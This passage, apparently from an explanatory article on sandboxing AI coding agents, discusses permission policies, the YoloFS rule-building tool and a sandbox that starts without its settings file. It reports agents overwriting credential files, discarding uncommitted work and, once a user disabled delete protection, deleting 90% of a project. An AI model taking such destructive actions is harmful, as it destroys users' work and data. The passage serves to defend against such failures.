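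Rules that are too loose or too strict can both cause harm. Zhong and colleagues identified inflexible policies as a cause in 130 of their 290 reports. Some policies let agents write anywhere in the project, and agents then overwrote credential files or discarded uncommitted work. Others blocked legitimate tasks until users switched the protection off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

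YoloFS tries to avoid both mistakes by letting users add rules as they work. When a program first tries to read a file in Ana's home directory, she can allow or refuse access and save her answer as a rule. The prompt names the file, which is easier to judge than a long command. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, while the success rate stayed about the same (99% compared with 98%). But the program that stood in for the user always chose "allow" and saved the answer whenever it could, so the experiment measured how often YoloFS interrupts people, not whether they would make good rules.

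A correct policy may also never take effect. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, starts even if it can't find its settings file, perhaps because Ana misspelled the filename. It then applies built-in restrictions, which don't include her rule against reading `private`. Anthropic warns users in its documentation not to take "a clean start as proof your settings loaded". Ana can check by putting a dummy file in `private` and trying to read it from a sandboxed command. The read should fail, and the shop's tests should still pass.
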